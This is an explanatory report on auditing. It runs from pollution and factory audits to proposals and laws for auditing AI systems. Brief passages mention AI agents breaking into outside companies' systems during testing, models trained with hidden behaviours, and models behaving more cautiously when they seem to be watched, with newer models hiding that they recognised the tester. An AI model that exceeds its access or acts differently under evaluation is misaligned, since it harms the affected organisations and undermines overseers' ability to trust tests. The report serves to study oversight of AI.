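In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

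Even so, everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in the new system, which changed four things:

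- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

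Rechecking one reading in five deters more than it may seem to. If an auditor invents five readings and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran the same checks on a sample of plants in the old system, without warning their auditors. For particulates, the fine particles in smoke, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, but the checks put 59 per cent above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where readings look compliant without looking suspiciously good. The checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

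Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement was not just the result of more honest firms joining the experiment. However, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that.

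Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many were still over the limit afterwards. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

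The result for emissions is less secure than the result for false reports because it depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduced the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

#### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It had too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. If it had paid auditors from a central fund but let plants choose them, auditors known for leniency would still have attracted work.

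The bonuses began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no such jump in the old system. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not assign them at random, and something else might have changed at the start of the year.

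The evidence for the repeat checks is more tentative. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a plant in the old system reported more accurately there, perhaps because they realised their readings could now be checked. There is no separate evidence for the effects of random assignment or central payment, so the Gujarat experiment does not show that auditors will tell the truth just because somebody else pays them.

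Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, because the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Factory audits and advance warning

Companies that buy clothes, toys or electronics from overseas suppliers often send auditors to check for child labour, underpaid wages and unsafe buildings. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing firm carried out between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another and allowed for other differences, such as the size of the audit team. These were the main results:

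| Circumstance | Recorded violations per audit |
|---|---|
| The factory or an agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, not all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, not all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly by chance |

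The effect of payment was smaller than the change in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things. Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones, whereas Short and colleagues had only the auditors' records and could not tell how many violations had been missed. The study by Short and colleagues was also not an experiment, so better factories might have been more willing to pay. This is less likely because buyers nearly always decided who paid, and the researchers' interviews suggested that the decision did not depend on a factory's record.

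Returning auditors may record fewer violations because they have befriended the managers, or because they look for the same problems as last time. People in the business told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to female auditors, which may explain the advantage of teams with women.

Announced visits give a factory several weeks to prepare. Managers can unlock the emergency exits, send child workers home and write a second set of wage records. They can also coach workers to say they never work on Sundays, and hint at what will happen to anyone who says otherwise. An auditor who hears the same answer from 20 coached workers has learned little more than from one. The auditor can look for Sunday deliveries in the shipping records, interview workers away from the factory, or arrive without notice. Managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that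 auditors also learn with experience to detect child labour even when no children are present.

It is therefore surprising that unannounced visits made so little measurable difference. Perhaps word of some visits got out, or perhaps factories could not hide most of the violations that auditors counted. The study cannot show whether either explanation is correct, so the case for surprise visits rests more on common sense than on the study's results.

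A certificate can be badly wrong about even basic safety. In August 2012, auditors certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. Short and colleagues write that locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them, in clear violation of the standard. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson does not explain why the workers could not get out. Managers can unlock doors before an announced visit, but barred windows are harder to hide, so advance warning was probably not the only problem.

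The following year, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed about 1,100 factory workers. Many retailers that bought from Bangladeshi factories then signed a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars making their suppliers' buildings safer. The agreement went further than most auditing, which may identify a danger without providing the money to remove it.

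### Which remedies would work for AI

AI auditors could report missing evidence the way financial auditors do, and they would not need a new law to start. If the invented hiring company refused to say which applicants were women, its auditor could issue a disclaimer of opinion on bias and give the refusal as the reason. A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts may not approve part of them. That rule would need to change for AI audits, which often cover separate questions. A sound result for warehouse jobs is still useful if the data for engineering jobs are missing. The auditor should state the gap in the same sentence as the result, so that the result is harder to quote without it.

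AI audits could also easily adopt the signed letter from management, in which the company would confirm that it had handed over every internal test of the audited system and every incident it knew about. Unless one of the new laws on AI audits applied, a false letter would probably be a breach of contract or, at worst, ordinary fraud, so the letter would deter dishonesty less than one backed by a specific criminal offence.

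Third parties could help answer some questions. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a company had used, which might reveal an undisclosed training run, and employers could confirm which version of a hiring tool they were running. But unlike a company's money, which its bank also records, much of the evidence about an AI system exists only inside the company. For example, when METR's investigators tested whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete, they compared them with messages that also came from OpenAI.

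#### Repeat checks, assignment and bonuses

Repeat checks suit any audit that produces a number. A second team could recalculate a random fifth of the impact ratios, or rerun a fifth of the tests. This is easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because smoke disperses, while a model can be retested later if the company keeps an exact copy. OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so outsiders could not have repeated a test on it. The second team should also collect its own data. If it reuses a file the company has doctored, it may catch the first auditor's mistakes but will not detect the doctoring.

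A public body could collect fees from AI companies, put them in a central fund and assign the auditors. This could work for hiring tools, since many employers use them and the audits are fairly similar. It would be harder for the most advanced models, because so few organisations can audit them. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. With only four or five candidates, a random draw might send experts on the internal workings of models to review a company's staff procedures.

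Auditors also need time to learn a complicated system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in fields where systems are complicated. The factory results are a reason to change the team's members during that time, even if the audit organisation stays the same.

Accuracy bonuses are the hardest part to copy, because somebody has to know the right answer. The second reading provided it in Gujarat, but there is no equivalent check on whether a company's safeguards are adequate. An organiser could instead plant faults in a system, much as Sheshadri and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into their 56 models, and reward auditors for finding them. Auditors might then concentrate on the kinds of fault that earn a bonus.

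#### Standards, licences and enforcement

The legal limit for particulates in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so two honest engineers with the same reading would agree on whether a plant had exceeded it. Honest AI auditors could disagree about the same hiring tool, giving it a ratio of 0.60 or 1.00 depending on whether they compared all applicants or only the qualified ones. A repeat check would not settle which comparison to use, and a bonus for matching the other auditor would only reward them for choosing the same one.

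Factory auditing has a milder form of the problem. Short and colleagues left some violations out of their count, including violations of the right to organise, because the rules did not apply everywhere or auditors interpreted them differently across countries.

*Outsider Oversight* found that nearly all the audit programmes it reviewed in other fields had specific standards. It considers environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports a closer parallel to AI audits, because vague criteria let a company earn approval without changing much. A company may also advertise a good result on one question to distract from another. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, used a civil liberties group's method to claim 100 per cent accuracy for all demographic groups, while facing legal action over how it had collected images of faces.

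Financial and pollution auditors can also lose their licences. Gujarat could withdraw a pollution auditor's certificate. After Wirecard's collapse, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies. Most AI auditors have no comparable licence, so a lenient one risks little except its reputation, and some clients may prefer leniency. Licensing does not guarantee good audits, as the American inspection results show, but it gives regulators a way to penalise bad ones.

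Strict standards and independent auditors do not always prevent failures, even together. Davis and colleagues say aviation has both, and that it tests the whole system when a requirement applies to the whole system. Yet two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the control software was updated without adequate review.

In Gujarat, the accurate reports went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. Most AI audit reports go only to the client, which can keep using a tool even if the audit finds that it passes women at 60 per cent of the rate for men.

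## Laws that require AI companies to be audited

A company that dislikes a voluntary audit can narrow its scope, shelve the report or decline to hire an auditor the next year. A law can take those choices away, but the company will decide anything the law leaves open. Lawmakers therefore have to specify which organisations and systems must be audited, who picks and pays the auditor, what the company must show the auditor, what it must publish, and what the penalty is for refusing.

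The table compares six arrangements. The White House Accord and the UK audits of recruitment tools are voluntary.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the company must show | What the public sees | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain automated hiring tools | The employer or the tool's supplier | Data for calculating impact ratios | A summary on the employer's website | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones |
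| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | The company | All relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The report, minus confidential parts | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The Commission investigates or appoints experts | Documents, information and access to the model | Nothing automatically | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
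| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | The developer | Material set by the act's access rules | Material set by its publication rules | Civil penalties |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | The company | Undefined | Undefined | None |
| UK audits of recruitment tools | Suppliers that agreed to take part | The data protection regulator | Whatever the supplier agreed to show | One report on all the audits, naming no supplier | None for declining |

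In four of the six, the company still picks and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring tool in the city unless it has been audited for bias within the past year and they give the required notices. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no job with the employer or the supplier and no financial interest in either beyond the audit fee.

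The law sets no minimum ratio, so if the invented company's tool passed women at 60 per cent of the rate for men, the company could comply by posting the ratio of 0.60 on its website and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might still sue it for discrimination. The audit also leaves out age and disability. *Null Compliance* avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because these audits measure only one kind of bias and only by race and gender.

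A bigger weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Suppose the invented company stops rejecting applicants automatically and shows recruiters each score beside the CV. If it maintains that the score counts for no more than the applicant's experience, it can conclude that it needs no audit. It does not have to report this conclusion to the city or prove that its recruiters treat the score that way.

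For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required material and found audit reports from 18, or about 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law.

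The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. An employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool, or reconsider whether the law covers it, and publish nothing. Researchers later searched for all the published audits and had found only 116 by early November 2024.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the review called enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

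Regulators who check only published audits also miss employers that never published one. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. The city relied partly on complaints, but received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know about, and those who tried might not have reached the right office. When investigators made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators directed only three correctly.

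Each day of using an unaudited tool can count as a separate violation, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. An employer that used one for 250 working days could owe $500 for the first day and up to $1,500 for each of the other 249, or up to $374,000 in all. Fines that large would probably persuade most employers to pay for an audit if they expected the city to catch them. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include written enforcement procedures and more checks that do not wait for a complaint.

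### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Companies have less room to decide whether Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers them, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that must be audited. Each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing the risks that its algorithms pose to elections, fundamental rights and public health.

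The company must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, and it must not hamper or unduly influence them. British companies owe their financial auditors a similar duty. An auditor of a video platform could ask for the internal tests of its recommendation system and question the engineers who ran them, and the platform would breach the act by refusing.

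Auditors reach a conclusion on each duty and then give an overall opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they cannot audit something, they must explain why in the report. Unless the opinion is positive, they must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt a plan for carrying them out or justify not carrying them out. The company must publish the audit report and its plan within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each cut. Anthropic, by contrast, refused to show British MPs the full version of METR's report.

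A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a defective complaints form can receive the same opinion as one that has neglected most of its duties. Several platforms received negative opinions in the first round of reports, which appeared in late 2024. Readers have to go through the individual conclusions to learn how serious the failures were.

Large accounting and consulting firms carried out most of these first audits. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that such firms might impose standard procedures on a field that needs more ambitious methods, and that subcontracting and tight timetables could weaken the audits. They also point out that the act requires companies to assess their algorithms but does not specify how.

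That leaves auditors in much the same position as those who had to give "fairness" a number. A platform might aim to review 90 per cent of reported posts within a day. The auditors can confirm from a sample that it reviewed 92 per cent, but this does not establish whether a day is fast enough or whether users report the most harmful posts. The detailed rules for these audits require the platform to give the auditors the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Auditors may reject the benchmarks, but checking a company against its own target is easier than defending a different one.

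Hartmann and colleagues cite concerns that large companies could use their market power against the auditors they pay. The act partly addresses this risk by prohibiting fees that depend on the result and by barring firms from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. An auditor also cannot sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the year before the audit or the year after it. But a firm can still sell the platform unrelated services, and the platform can choose a different firm the next year.

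Other laws let regulators choose the auditor. Terzis and colleagues note that under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law for large technology companies, the Commission can appoint outside auditors to help with its inspections. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can choose an expert to report on a platform and make the platform pay. An auditor chosen by a regulator has much less reason to please the company, but nobody has yet tested whether this leads to more critical reports on AI companies.

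### Inspection powers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to investigate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but does not require yearly outside audits of them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from providers. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider for withholding that access or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

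The act classes most hiring tools as high-risk but is more lenient with their suppliers, which can assess their own compliance before putting the tools on the market. Hartmann and colleagues treat this as a form of internal auditing and cite the objection that it does not provide enough oversight.

So far, the Commission has asked AI providers for information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the first formal requests on 29 August, and that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents to October.

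Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. A voluntary auditor could only have asked again or reported that the documents were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests to providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

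According to Stanciuc, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The public has not seen those replies, so it cannot yet judge whether the companies were more candid with the Commission than with their own evaluators.

#### Whether the act covers research models

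Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers testing. As Huxiu explains, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Many of a provider's duties also apply only once it has placed a model on the EU market. On a strict reading, a company could run a dangerous model in its own laboratory for months without having to give the Commission a risk assessment.

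Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the act. The act's preamble partly supports this. It treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it in a product of its own, and it exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot might not qualify for this exemption, but that is harder to argue for a model that has only been tested.

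Stanciuc also reports a narrower argument from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. If the exemption covers all such testing, the Commission's powers will be weakest when, according to Apollo Research, outside evaluators are most needed. A narrower exemption, however, might require universities and small companies to do paperwork for experiments they run only internally. Lawmakers could limit the exemption according to a model's abilities or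 its access to outside systems, instead of whether it has been released.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois goes further than the EU by requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind and says the audit requirement starts in 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, each developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. The act also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing audit results.

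Developers write these frameworks themselves. One company might promise to test every model for dangerous abilities once a week during training, and another might promise to test "as appropriate". An auditor could find that the first company missed two weeks and the second kept its promise, even though the first tested far more. The audit would be more informative if the auditor also had to judge whether the framework was adequate, although this is harder and more disputed than checking compliance.

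The Illinois act may cover research models more easily than the AI Act does. According to Huxiu, it applies to companies that develop frontier models as well as those that deploy them. Its main disclosure duties depend on deployment, but its yearly audits and assessments of internal use give outsiders an indirect view of what happens during training. The first audits are more than a year away, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

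Two other states are deciding who may audit AI systems. Transparency Coalition reports that California will set up a register of AI auditors and bar unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits, and that a second California law starts work on standards for auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. A register would at least let the state exclude a dishonest auditor, but until the standards exist, registration will be weak evidence of an auditor's competence.

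### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over frontier models. The companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

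This is a sensible structure, and large companies use a similar one for their accounts. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Their promise about the directors is weaker. They "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

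Stan points out that the terms set no date by which auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and receive its first report two years later. The terms also do not specify what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the report, or what happens if a company does not hire an auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. If one company hired a specialist with full access and another hired the consultancy that designed its safety controls, both could say they had met their commitments. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined. OpenAI already counts Goodfire's largely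 advisory work towards its commitments.

The accord may still be useful, because a company that has publicly promised an audit will find it harder to refuse one. The signatories also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, in which case lawmakers will have to settle the points the accord leaves open.

### When a regulator asks instead of ordering

A public body that can legally compel an audit may still choose to ask for cooperation. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools with their consent. It could have ordered compulsory audits, with heavy fines for suppliers that refused.

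The ICO's November 2024 report contained findings that an outsider would have struggled to make. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which is too unreliable even for testing bias. Some suppliers had collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely without the candidates' knowledge. Someone who sent test CVs to such a tool might have noticed the filter, but would not have discovered that the supplier kept a database of people who had never applied.

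The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the suppliers accepted all of them in full or in part. Many of the private auditors in the study by Schiff and colleagues could not expect such a good response. The suppliers knew that the regulator could issue an order later, so their consent was somewhat less voluntary than that of a company that lets METR in.

Relying on cooperation limited which suppliers the ICO audited and what it published. Suppliers with the worst practices had the most reason to decline, so the audits cannot show how common the problems are across the industry. The report also did not name the suppliers, so an employer who read it would learn that some tools guess ethnicity from names, but not whether the tool it was about to buy was one of them. A supplier's acceptance of a recommendation also does not mean that it has carried it out.

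A regulator might combine the two methods by starting with voluntary audits to learn how an industry works, while staff are still willing to explain things, and then using what it learns to decide which records to demand from companies that didn't volunteer. It would need to tell volunteers in advance how it would handle any breaches it found, because later companies would be less likely to volunteer if they expected fines for admitting a fault.

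### Cost, scarce auditors and box-ticking

Companies are likely to object first to the cost. California counts a frontier developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Even at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a basic audit would cost such a company less than 0.12 per cent of its revenue, but the same expense could ruin a start-up. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to take part if audits are too expensive, and wants the requirements to match the risk. To address this, Illinois covers only large developers, and New York City lets employers that use the same tool share an audit. However, a size limit can exempt a small company whose hiring tool rejects thousands of people.

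The objection that there are too few auditors is harder to answer. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team, and those that could would compete for staff with the companies they audit.

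A legal duty to be audited might lead more people to train as auditors by creating steady demand for them. The timetable must be realistic, because if lawmakers demand audits before enough competent auditors exist, companies will hire whoever is available. Illinois has allowed more than a year between passing its law and requiring the first audits, while the companies in the White House Accord gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models avoids this problem by excusing a developer that has searched for a qualified outside evaluator and failed to find one, but a company that doesn't want an evaluator may not search hard.

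Chiodo also thinks that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they "need access to people, primarily". A company could comply with a badly drafted access rule by sending all its documents without explaining them. Article 37 guards against this by requiring the company to answer questions.

Critics also fear that compulsory audits will turn into box-ticking, and New York City's experience supports them. An employer there meets its duty to have an audit once an auditor has calculated every ratio correctly, even if the tool has nothing to do with the job. Legal audits may also replace broader ethical ones if clients ask only for what the law covers.

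Yet a fixed measure lets readers compare employers and prevents a company from choosing whichever measure makes it look best. The Comptroller's staff could find problems in the published audits because the law specified what they should contain. Lawmakers could keep a few compulsory measures and require auditors to report any other serious risk they notice. They could also require retesting when a system changes, since a yearly audit of a model that changes every month soon goes out of date. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that involves retesting every quarter.

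A legal right to test a model does not guarantee that the model will behave normally during the test. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. Chiodo recommends observing a model when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary conversations do not help auditors to anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples and designed tests. The company holds the records of ordinary use, so a law that gave auditors only the right to query the model would not give them those samples.
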